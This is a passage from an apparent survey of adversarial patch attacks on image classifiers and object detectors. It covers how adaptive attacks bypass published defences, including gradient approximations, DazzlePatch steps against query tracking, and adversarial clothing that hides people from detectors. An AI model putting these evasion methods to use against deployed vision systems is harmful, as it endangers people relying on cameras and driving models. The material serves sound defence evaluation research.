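Hayes had considered an attacker who knows about the watermarking filter but not its exact settings. Running the usual attack against the defended classifier fails because, once the filter blacks out the patch, small changes inside it no longer affect the output. Hayes therefore spread the altered pixels out so that they formed no dense region. When the attacker could change 2% of the pixels anywhere in the picture, which is no longer a patch attack, the filter repaired only 4.6% of the images instead of 98.0%. When Hayes confined the altered pixels to 5% of the picture, the filter still repaired 91.2%, and Hayes concluded that it was sufficient against existing attacks limited to a small area.

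Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed that an attacker can defeat the filter by changing only pixels inside the patch. They used backward pass differentiable approximation, treating the filter as the identity function when computing gradients. The true gradient for a blacked-out pixel is zero, but the approximate gradient measures how the loss would change if that pixel of the *filtered* image changed, which is usually not zero. The attacker can therefore keep improving the patch while the filter is hiding it.

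Local gradient smoothing needed no such substitute, because most of it is ordinary arithmetic that software can differentiate. For a single pixel value x, the product rule gives

dT/dx = (1 − λg) − λx · dg/dx

The first term is the share of the pixel's value that the filter keeps. The second is how changing the pixel alters its contrast with its neighbours, and therefore how much the filter darkens it. An attacker who uses both terms can look for a patch that fools the classifier without being darkened too much. The choice of blocks and the cap on λg involve abrupt thresholds, but Chiang and colleagues found that the rest of the filter provided enough gradient information for the attack to work.

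They used the same networks as the original papers, Inception-v3 for smoothing and VGG-19 for watermarking, and first confirmed that they could largely reproduce the reported robustness. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. Both attacks repeat the fast gradient sign method in small steps, but only the adaptive one accounts for the filter.

| Filter | Attack | 42 pixels | 52 pixels | 60 pixels |
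|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | Ignores the filter | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Local gradient smoothing | Adaptive | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the filter | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | Adaptive | 13 | 8 | 5 |

These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image. An attacker free to choose any position could do at least as much damage, so even the low figures may overstate the filters' robustness. The results led Chiang and colleagues to develop a certified defence, covered in a later section.

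Naseer and colleagues had tested smoothing against backward pass differentiable approximation and concluded that smoothing was highly resistant to it. The attack produced the chosen wrong label on 88% of images without a filter and 18% with smoothing. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) similarly found that this kind of attack reduced accuracy by only about seven percentage points with smoothing, but sharply with watermarking.

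The approximation probably explains this result. Naseer and colleagues ignored the filter in the backward pass, in effect treating it as the identity. This gives the attacker no information about how contrast triggers darkening, even though the filter's formula contains it. But the same approximation was adequate in *RADAP* (2023), a face recognition study that used it against smoothing and found that the filter gave only weak protection.

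An attacker can also add the missing information manually. *Detection Defenses* (2023), which attacks networks that estimate motion between video frames, combines a differentiable approximation of the smoothing filter with a penalty on sharp changes inside the patch. This makes the optimisation favour patches with less contrast for the filter to suppress.

Smoothing is still used because it is fast. *Beyond Crash* (2026) chose it as a defence for a driving model partly because several alternatives would have delayed each camera frame much more. In tests on 14 simulated routes against patches meant to hijack the vehicle, smoothing only weakened the attack slightly near the end of long routes. Even after smoothing, local change was 10.3 times as strong inside the patch as in the surrounding background.

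### Damage to images that nobody attacked

Digital watermarking is a filter that blacks out the part of an image that most influences the label. In a patched image this is usually the patch, but in a clean image it may be the object itself. Naseer and colleagues found that the filter left Inception-v3 less accurate on clean images than on patched ones. Chiang and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 45.3% on clean images and 59.3% under an attack that did not take the filter into account.

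Hayes reported a smaller loss, from 74.2% to 65.4% on VGG-19. Chiang and colleagues found that both filters depend heavily on their settings, and that settings that made watermarking more resistant to patches also made it worse on clean images. Smoothing has a similar but milder trade-off. Lowering λ from 2.3 to 1.5 raised clean accuracy from 71.1% to 72.7% but cut accuracy under 60-pixel patches from 69.4% to 55.7%.

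Most images in ordinary use are clean, so these losses can outweigh the benefit. By Naseer and colleagues' figures for 42-pixel patches, watermarking raises overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of all images carry a patch, and smoothing only if more than about 7% do. A filter could still be worthwhile below these rates if errors on attacked images did much more harm than other errors. Both calculations, however, assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the patch to the filter.

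Against an adaptive attacker, a filter can make the classifier less accurate than it would be with no defence. Chiang and colleagues tested small networks on CIFAR-10 with 2×2-pixel patches that the attacker could place anywhere. Accuracy under attack was 25.4% without a filter, 24.2% with smoothing and 20.2% with watermarking. On handwritten digits, it was 80.1% without a filter and 60.7% with smoothing, although smoothing lowered clean accuracy by only one percentage point. This may be because a patch can push its block over the filter's threshold, so that the filter also darkens real detail nearby.

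Larger patches gave a different result. With five-by-five-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, watermarking raised accuracy from 0.4% without a filter to 15.6%, while smoothing raised it only to 0.5%. However, watermarking also reduced accuracy on clean images from 66.5% to 45.3%.

### Adaptive attacks on the defences against universal perturbations

Akhtar and colleagues did not test their rectifying network against an adaptive attacker. They acknowledged that an attacker could compute gradients through the rectifier and the classifier together, since both are neural networks, and suggested keeping the rectifier secret. They also expected their detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily.

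Borkar and colleagues later ran the missing test on CaffeNet, using the original 2016 algorithm with full access to the rectifier. The resulting perturbation had a fooling rate of 87%, compared with 90% on the undefended network, so the rectifier gave almost no protection once the attacker knew it. They attacked only the rectifier, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would have caught the perturbation.

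Borkar and colleagues also attacked their own defence, after further training the regeneration units on perturbations computed against the defended network. This is a form of adversarial training that leaves the original classifier unchanged. The same algorithm then reached a fooling rate of at most 42%, even after 600 passes through the attacker's images. Under a gradient-based universal attack, the defended ResNet-152 was 73.1% accurate, almost the same as the 72.7% that Mummadi and colleagues reported for shared adversarial training. The extra training may therefore account for much of the robustness, but Borkar and colleagues give no result for an adaptive attack on the defence without that training.

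No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on selective feature regeneration. Zhang and colleagues describe both defences in a 2021 survey but name adversarial training as the only method that strong white-box attacks had not broken. Naseer and colleagues' smoothing filter also passed its creators' adaptive test before Chiang and colleagues broke it. The 42% fooling rate is therefore better treated as the minimum an attacker can achieve than as a measure of the defence's robustness.

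## Learned patch detectors and image repair

Digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing search for a patch with a fixed rule and darken whatever the rule picks out. Later defences have more elaborate ways of finding the patch, and many also try to restore the picture. The full process has four steps:

1. Locate the region that may be a patch.
2. Remove it by masking its pixels.
3. Fill the hole with plausible content.
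4. Classify the repaired picture.

Some defences stop after the first step and raise an alarm, and others skip the third and classify the image with the patch area left blank. Defences differ most in how they locate the patch. The table lists the signal each one uses, drawing on the reviews in *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) and *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025).

| Defence | Sign of a patch | Response |
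|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | The region also changes the labels of other images | Alarm |
| Jujutsu | The region also changes the labels of other images | Masks and fills |
| Segment and Complete | A trained network recognises patch pixels | Completes the outline and masks |
| PatchZero | A trained network recognises patch pixels | Masks |
| Jedi | Pixel values in the region are unusually varied | Masks and fills |
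| DIFFender, DiffPAD | A diffusion model's reconstruction differs from the picture | Masks and fills |
| PAD | The region does not fit the rest of the scene | Masks |
| SpaNN | Strong activations form unusual clusters | Alarm |

### Moving the suspicious region to another picture

A reusable patch changes the label of almost any picture, whereas a piece of an ordinary photograph usually does not. SentiNet tests for this by pasting the suspicious region onto 100 other images and counting how many change their label. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, refined the idea. Their defence handles each image as follows:

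1. Compute a saliency map, averaged over noisy copies of the image.
2. Replace each value in the map with the average of its neighbourhood, so that dense clusters stand out and isolated peaks fade.
3. Draw a box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the picture.
4. Copy the contents of the box into two other pictures, over the part that has the least influence on their labels.
5. If both pictures now receive the original image's label, treat the box as a patch. Otherwise, accept the original label.
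6. Mask some or all of the box, fill it in with a generative network, and classify the result. If the label is still the same, treat the detection as a false alarm.

The position in step 4 matters because a box pasted at random might cover the main object. The classifier would then label the picture by the pasted content, even if that content were harmless.

Chen and colleagues tested patches covering 5% to 7% of the image on four image datasets. The first five steps caught 95.9% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.3% of clean ones. When the defender masked the whole box, step 6 cut false alarms to 0.7% with almost no loss of detection. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the complete defence caught 96.9% of attacked images with 1.7% false alarms. SentiNet, which they ran for comparison, caught 73.0% with 7.7% false alarms.

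Even a 1.7% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch, then out of 100,000 images the defence would catch 97 of the 100 patched ones and wrongly flag about 1,740 clean ones. About 95% of its alarms would be false.

After repair, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 77.5% of the attacked ImageNet images that it had labelled correctly before the attack. Because it excludes images the network had already mislabelled, this figure isn't comparable with accuracy on a whole test set. Masking alone reached 75.2%, so filling in the masked area helped little on ImageNet. It helped much more in recognising celebrities' faces, where it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 64.6%.

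Chen and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks. The first added a penalty on saliency inside the patch, so that the box would land elsewhere. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% without the defence to 4.9% with it. They explain that a patch must strongly influence the label to work, and the penalty removes that influence.

The second attack trained the patch to keep working when half of its pixels were missing. It succeeded 48% of the time on average when the defender masked half of the box, and 22% when the defender masked all of it. It did better than the first attack against full masking, although only the first was designed to avoid detection, which suggests that the first attack was far from the best available. Computation severely limited the first attack. The researchers averaged the saliency map over five noisy copies instead of 50 and trained on 200 images, and one patch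 still took about 18 days.

Jujutsu's main limitation is that it assumes a reusable patch aimed at one label. When Chen and colleagues tried to extend it to attackers who accept any wrong label, they had "very limited success". A patch made for one image may also have no effect on the two other pictures, and Jujutsu then accepts the wrong label at step 5.

### Entropy, scene mismatch and clusters

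Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value i. Entropy is 0 when the window is a single shade of grey and 8 when 256 shades are equally common. Jedi slides the window across the picture and keeps the places where entropy exceeds a threshold based partly on the picture and partly on statistics from clean images. It then discards scattered places, uses a trained network to complete the outline of the rest, and fills in the region.

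PAD makes two maps of the image, one marking regions whose content seems unrelated to their surroundings and the other marking regions whose texture differs from the rest of the image. It combines the maps, applies a threshold, and then uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, to get a precise outline of the suspected patch.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues object to relying on a single threshold, because an attacker can shape the patch to look like a clean image at that threshold. Their detector, SpaNN, looks at how the picture's statistics change over many thresholds:

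1. Take the output of the network's first convolutional layer and add up its channels to get a single map.
2. Make 20 black-and-white copies of the map. The first keeps every position with an activation of at least 0% of the maximum, the second 5%, and so on up to 95%.
3. In each copy, group neighbouring positions into clusters and ignore groups of fewer than four.
4. Record the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, how much this distance varies between clusters, and the number of positions kept.
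5. Feed the resulting 80 numbers to a small trained network, which returns a score between 0 and 1.

As the threshold rises, the number of positions kept drops sooner in attacked images than in clean ones, probably because the patch produces the highest activations and the rest of the picture falls far below that maximum.

The researchers tested SpaNN on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On ImageNet, it correctly identified 96.7% of images as clean or attacked when the attacked ones carried one successful patch, and 97.3% when they carried four. Jedi, adapted to raise an alarm whenever its repair changed the label, scored 89.1% and 80.0%. On photographs of people, with patches meant to hide the people from an object detector, SpaNN scored 90.2% and Jedi 68.9%.

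SpaNN can also detect patches that fail to change the network's output. On ImageNet, it detected these with 96.4% accuracy, while Jedi's accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing. Missing a failed patch does no immediate harm, but an operator may still want to know that someone attempted an attack.

### Patches that do not stand out

Most of these defences rely on a patch being conspicuous in some way, but Dutta and Zhang's attack, IAP, makes patches that are hard to notice. It looks for a position where the network is sensitive but people are unlikely to notice changes, such as a richly textured area. Starting with the picture's own pixels, it changes their brightness while preserving their basic colour, and penalises changes that people would notice. It stops when the network is 90% confident in the chosen label or after 1,000 steps.

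The researchers made a separate patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Each patch covered 14% of the picture and was aimed at the label "toaster". The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 gave that label. The middle column is for patches made by projected gradient descent, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels out of 255.

| Defence | Brown and colleagues' sticker | Faint patch | IAP |
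|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Segment and Complete | 2.7 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 92.1 | 98.6 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 68.2 | 78.6 |

A low figure means that the label "toaster" went away, not that the correct label came back.

IAP did this without being adaptive, since Dutta and Zhang optimised the patches against ResNet-50 alone before testing them on the defences. An attacker who included the defence in the optimisation could do at least as well, so these failures are much stronger evidence than successes against the same patches would have been.

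A patch can be obvious to people and still get past defences. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the attacked picture 94.5% of the time for faint patches and 4.2% of the time for IAP. Yet four of the six defences let at least 79% of the faint patches through.

Dutta and Zhang also checked whether the patches drew the network's attention, using Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of a picture support a label. Averaged over four networks, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch in about 70% of cases. On ResNet-50, the network in the table, the share was only 53.7%, so the point was inside the patch almost half of the time. Jujutsu still stopped almost none of the attacks, though the comparison is rough because it uses a different saliency map. Its transplant test may well have failed too, because each patch was tailored to a single picture.

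### Comparing defences for object detectors

Researchers have usually tested defences for object detectors on different patches and detectors, so their results are hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The table gives the average precision for detecting people in images with patches meant to hide them. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more people with fewer false detections. The last column gives the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

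| Defence | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not given |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to locate them. The patches in one test were designed to fool detectors with no defence in place. Even so, gradient smoothing, a simple filter from 2018, did better than three of the newer defences.

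Finding the patch accurately was not enough to restore detection. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches most closely, but NutNet was better at stopping attacks, even though its masks were only average in accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences adaptively. Segment and Complete was easy to bypass, while PAD kept most of its performance. This makes sense because a trained segmentation network provides gradients that an attacker can use to fool both the network and the object detector with the same patch. PAD's several stages, and the large model at the end, make useful gradients much harder to obtain.

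PAD's result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack may have failed for lack of useful gradients, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so a thorough attack of 1,000 steps on one image would take more than eight hours. It is also too slow for live video. In tests with printed patches, several other defences did better than PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

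Zheng and colleagues also found that DIFFender withstood adaptive attacks better than NutNet, which they attribute to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. They consider Jedi relatively robust because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the patch. But when Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to escape SpaNN, Jedi's detection rate fell well below what its creators had reported under adaptive attack. Part of this drop may be harmless, since the version of Jedi they tested raises an alarm only if its repair changes the output, and a patch too weak to affect the output may not trigger the alarm.

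### Familiar and unfamiliar patches

A detector that learns from examples may recognise only patches similar to those examples. Zheng and colleagues found that Segment and Complete gave almost no help against two kinds of natural-looking patch. They then retrained it on their collection of 94 types of patch. For two attacks missing from the collection, average precision rose from 4.2 to 71.3 and from 34.3 to 64.5. However, nobody had optimised either attack against the retrained detector.

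Patch detectors can be much less accurate on patches they were not trained on. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate clean images from patched ones, using features from a standard image network. They used ten ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues' collection, training on one at a time. The best detector was 99.3% accurate on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet when the test images carried the same patch as the training images. On the other nine patches, the best average accuracies were 79.9% and 76.9%, and adding random noise to the test images lowered these by another five or six percentage points.

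Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect results "can provide a false sense of security". The same caution applies to their results on unfamiliar patches, because nobody had optimised those patches against the detector. An adaptive attacker would do so, and would probably push accuracy well below 77%.

### Clothes instead of patches

Real attackers may not limit themselves to the patch sizes that patch detectors were trained on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed an adversarial pattern on a shirt and trousers. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a person seen from many angles, against three versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN. One had no defence, one was adversarially trained on faint perturbations, and one limited the size of the network's internal features. They then tested the clothes against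 nine defences, seven of which they had not used in the optimisation.

Two people wore the clothes and turned around in front of a camera. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the detector drew no sufficiently confident and accurate box around the person. The attack succeeded in 96.1% of frames without a defence, and neither Segment and Complete nor NAPGuard changed that rate. Jedi lowered it to 87.5%, gradient smoothing to 82.8% and adversarial training to 64.8%.

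The results for Segment and Complete and NAPGuard exactly match those for the undefended detector, both for this set of clothes and for the three others that the researchers made. Presumably neither defence found anything to remove. In simulation, however, Segment and Complete lowered average precision from 88.5 to 48.5 when the clothes had a harmless random pattern, so it seems to have reacted to that pattern.

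The nine defences did not include PAD. It's also debatable whether the test was a fair measure of patch detectors, which were designed for patches that cover only part of an object. If the pattern covers most of a person, even a perfect detector would not be enough, because removing the pattern would also remove the person. Still, a defence is not much use to anyone running a camera if a patterned shirt and trousers can defeat it.

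### What an attacker gives up by hiding

Defenders have a good reply to all this, which is that a patch optimised to escape detection may no longer work as an attack. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested this on SpaNN by training patches to minimise

(1 − γ) · L(p) + γ · S(p)

where L(p) is low when patch p hides people from the object detector, S(p) is SpaNN's average score, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. They tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and made five patches for each. At the values where SpaNN began to miss attacks, the patches lost their power to hide people faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them.

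Other results are consistent with this. Jujutsu's saliency penalty made patches far less successful. The two kinds of natural-looking patch that defeated Segment and Complete were also weak. They left an undefended detector with an average precision of 71 to 73, while three more conspicuous kinds reduced it to 34 to 44.

The SpaNN test, however, covers only single square patches, one object detector (YOLOv2) and one collection of photographs. There was no adaptive test on image classifiers, where SpaNN's ordinary results were best.

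Byrd Victorica and colleagues also measured separately how often the patch hid a person from the undefended detector and how often SpaNN raised an alarm. The alarm rate covered all patched images, including those where the attack failed. An operator needs to know how often the patch hides a person and SpaNN raises no alarm on the same image. If a patch hides people in 40% of images and SpaNN catches 60% of all patched images, both failures could occur together in anywhere from 0 to 40% of images.

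The search for patches that evade SpaNN may also have been weak, because SpaNN's thresholds and clustering block gradients, as some filters do, and the researchers describe no way around this. If the gradients were poor, the search may have weakened the patches without making them much harder to detect. An attack that used a smooth approximation of thresholding and clustering might find a better balance between strength and concealment.

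IAP shows that a patch can be hidden without becoming less effective. Its patches had a success rate of 99.5% without a defence, slightly higher than the ordinary sticker's, and still got past most defences. However, the attacker had to edit each picture digitally, with a new patch for each, and the patch had to be fairly large. On another network, the success rate was 99.4% for patches covering 14% of the picture but only 72.2% for patches covering 2%. SpaNN was not tested against these patches, so it's unclear whether it would have detected them.

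Patch size probably matters most. To test the defence that limits the size of internal features, Zhang and colleagues made new patches against the defended detector. At the usual patch size, the defended detector had an average precision of at least 53, against 37 for the undefended one. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and high, the advantage disappeared. They kept the number of adjustable pixels the same, so the attacker gained only from covering more of the person. Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by hiding, using patches that covered 20% of the box around a person. That loss may therefore be much smaller for an attacker who can use a larger area.

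## Why a defence that stops one attack fails against an adaptive one

Testing a defence against one patch shows only whether it stops that patch, and the attacker can make others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this as an asymmetry, because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### The attacker's problem with a detector added

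Without a detector, the attacker looks for an image that the threat model allows and that the classifier gets wrong. A detector adds a second condition, so the attacker has to find an image x′ in A(x) such that

k(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) < τ

Here A(x) is the set of images that the attacker can make from x, k(x′) is the label the classifier gives to x′, y is the correct label, D is the detector's score and τ is the threshold for an alarm. The defence protects the image only if no image in A(x) both gets a wrong label and avoids an alarm. A test with ready-made patches tries only a few images in A(x), and those patches were designed only to cause a wrong label.

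An invented linear example shows how strict a detector has to be. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 4, and this lead depends on a weighted sum of the values of a patch's 1,000 pixels, with weights of average size 0.02. An attacker who can move each pixel by 0.5 can shift the lead by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10, which is more than enough for the attack to succeed.

A detector that raises an alarm if any pixel moves by more than 0.25 would catch every patch in a test of the original attack, which moves every pixel by 0.5. But an attacker who knows the limit can move each pixel by 0.25 and still shift the lead by 5, which is enough. To protect this image, the detector would have to keep the movement below 0.2 per pixel, since 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4. Against a patch of 2,000 pixels, the limit would have to be below 0.1.

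A detector can also fail because it checks for a change the attacker doesn't need to make. Suppose it raises an alarm when the patch's average brightness changes, and half of the weights are positive and half are negative. The attacker can raise 500 pixels and lower the other 500 by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged and still shifts the lead by 10.

Real networks are not linear, so nobody can work out the necessary limit this easily. But attackers have met two conditions at once even when a defence's creators expected the conditions to conflict. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that checks for two properties of ordinary photographs and raises an alarm if either is missing. Random noise hardly affects the classifier's output on these photographs, yet a gradient attack can change their label in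 a few steps. A barely successful adversarial example usually fails the noise test because it lies so close to a decision boundary. A very confident one lies so far from the boundary that changing its label again takes too many steps.

Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original image. If a point on the line failed the noise test, they moved towards the high-confidence example. If it needed too many steps, they moved back towards the boundary, and if it failed both tests, they started again with a new adversarial example. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images.

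### The record from 2017 to 2020

Three studies in these years each attacked several published defences, most of them meant to resist faint changes made for single images. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *Obfuscated Gradients* then studied nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that gave the attacker no useful direction, and its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

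By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against some adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences, and the creators of 12 of them confirmed the results.

This doesn't mean that every defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and they counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell substantially below the reported figure, even if it stayed well above zero. For example, one randomised defence's accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network reached without it.

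None of the 13 was a patch defence. The closest was a filter against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, anywhere in the picture. Its reported accuracy on handwritten digits was more than 75% when an attacker changed 55 pixels, but the tests used only adversarial examples made for the unfiltered network. When Tramèr and colleagues optimised their attack through the filter, they needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network. The two patch filters that Chiang and colleagues broke had the same weakness.

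### Hidden gradients

A gradient attack can fail even though a harmful change exists nearby, because the gradient doesn't point towards it. *Obfuscated Gradients* identifies three ways a defence can cause this, and an attacker can get around each.

| What spoils the gradient | Example | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with no useful gradient | Rounding pixel values | Uses a smooth substitute in the backward pass |
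| Random choices | Resizing the image at random | Averages the gradient over many random choices |
| Very long computations | Cleaning the image in a long loop | Searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged |

One defence resized and padded each image at random. The paper that proposed it called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested. A later attack averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%.

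One of the 13 defences was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer of the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch many values on or off. The loss forms a series of small plateaus, and the gradient describes only the plateau the image is on. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each step. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. A network of the same design keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence made the network much less robust.

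This history is a reason for caution about PAD and DIFFender, two of the patch defences that Zheng and colleagues found hardest to attack. Their resistance may come from poor gradients and randomness, neither of which protected the earlier defences once attackers found a way around it.

### Side effects of known attacks

Some detectors respond to a by-product of existing attacks that a new attack can avoid. One of the 13 defences compared an image's class scores with and without random noise, and its creators reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. This method easily catches projected gradient descent because that attack keeps raising the wrong class's score long after the label has changed, which makes the classifier more confident than it is about ordinary photographs.

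An attacker doesn't need that extra confidence. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked image until its class scores matched the photograph's. This always fooled the classifier, and two versions of the detector caught only 17% and 10% of the attacks. When the researchers also averaged over the noise during the search, the detector caught none.

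The conspicuous texture of many patches may also be a by-product, since IAP's hard-to-notice patches often succeeded. By contrast, Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network, and Zheng and colleagues think it is hard to evade because suppressing those activations also weakens the patch. Even so, Zmask did poorly against ordinary patches, with the second-lowest average score of the nine uncertified defences in their comparison.

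### Weak test attacks

Some defences looked robust only because their creators stopped the attack too early. One of the 13 combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, and its creators reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a ten-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues gradually strengthened the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
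| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different kind of attack on the surviving images | 5 |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0 |

None of this required any insight into the defence. The other kind of attack started from an image the networks already misclassified and moved along the decision boundary towards the original image, so it could succeed where projected gradient descent had got stuck.

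Rao and colleagues' results showed that patch tests are just as sensitive to the length of the search. Testing patches in only one position is also a weak attack.

### Components that the attacker can target

A complicated defence may depend on one vulnerable part. One of the 13 defences combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, but on CIFAR-10 all of these used the internal features of a single VGG network. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until those features matched those of a photograph from another class. The rest of the defence then received features that looked ordinary for that class, and the attack succeeded every time.

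Learned patch detectors, such as Segment and Complete, add learned parameters that attackers can exploit. A fixed rule has no such parameters, but attackers can still design patches that evade it, as they did with local gradient smoothing.

### Changes in the threat model

An attacker may also use a size, number or type of patch that the defender did not plan for. Of these, the number mattered least in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Putting three patches in an image instead of one lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by about five points, from 87.4 to 82.1 with NutNet, from 86.6 to 81.3 with PAD, and from 32.2 to 27.1 with no defence.

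Larger patches were easier for the defences to find, yet the object detector still performed worse on them. Natural-looking patches caused more trouble. Zheng and colleagues found that the overall statistics of these patches were far from those of the others, so learned defences may not recognise them. They found little difference in fine, high-frequency detail, although the usual explanation is that natural-looking patches contain less of it and are therefore harder to detect.

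### Defences that track an attacker's queries

A black-box attacker often sends a model thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and keeps the changes that help. Query-tracking defences store past queries and flag a new one that looks like part of such a series. They are not designed to stop attacks built on a substitute model, which may need no queries to the target model.

The papers introducing three recent defences reported that OARS, an adaptive attack that had beaten earlier query-tracking defences, never succeeded against them. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested these claims in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and broke all three defences to some degree.

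GWAD, which examines how each query differs from the one before, had not been tested against attacks with an L-infinity limit. Ali and colleagues used the Square Attack, a standard method that tries random square-shaped changes. With a limit of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, it succeeded on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The change of threat model does not fully explain this result, because with an L-infinity limit of 0.01 the attack still succeeded on 63.8% of images, and almost all of those also met the different limit used in GWAD's original tests.

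The effectiveness of QPA, which groups similar queries and judges each group as a whole, also depended on the choice of norm. The Square Attack succeeded against it on 1.0% of images with an L2 limit and 32.5% with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Changing 150 squares at a time and restarting the attack four times raised this to 67.5%.

AdvQDet was harder to beat. It compares images using a network trained to recognise altered copies, and it typically detects an attack within three queries. Ali and colleagues designed a new attack for it, DazzlePatch:

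1. Cut out the central part of the picture, for example 170 by 170 pixels out of 224 by 224.
2. For each query, paste this centre into a different photograph, so that successive queries look less alike.
3. Optimise the centre until the label changes, then continue until the model is confident in the wrong label.
4. Put the original border back and submit the result.

The attack's final image differs only faintly from the original, so despite the name, this is not a patch attack in the usual sense. The table shows the percentage of 200 ImageNet images on which the attack had succeeded by each stage. In the last column, the defender also randomly cropped and resized every query.

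| L-infinity limit | Restarts so far | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 39.0 | 21.5 |
| 0.07 | 15 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| 0.09 | 21 | 75.5 | 49.0 |

AdvQDet originally used a limit of 0.05. At that limit, the defence still stopped the attack on 61% of images, but not on the rest. Restarts are realistic because a defender cannot store queries forever. An attacker can wait until the defender clears them, then try again with a different random start.

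AdvQDet also raised many false alarms on similar-looking classes. On German road signs, it wrongly flagged 31.8% of 30 km/h speed-limit signs as copies of a sign from another class, and a looser similarity threshold raised this to 90.7%. When AdvQDet flags a query, it returns the stored label of the most similar earlier picture, so a false alarm can produce a wrong label even when nobody is attacking.

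An attacker who uses queries to train a universal perturbation or a reusable patch would send many different photographs anyway. Query tracking may therefore help even less against these attacks, but Ali and colleagues did not test this.

### What a failed adaptive attack shows

A failed adaptive attack is still evidence that a defence is robust, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more thorough. One of the 13 defences used a separate detector for each class, trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, but doubling the number of steps and trying ten random starts lowered it by only one more percentage point. They thought a much stronger attack was improbable because the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and the attack was simple enough that a mistake in it was unlikely.

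*Obfuscated Gradients* failed to disprove the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still resists adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to larger models.

### When raising the attacker's cost helps

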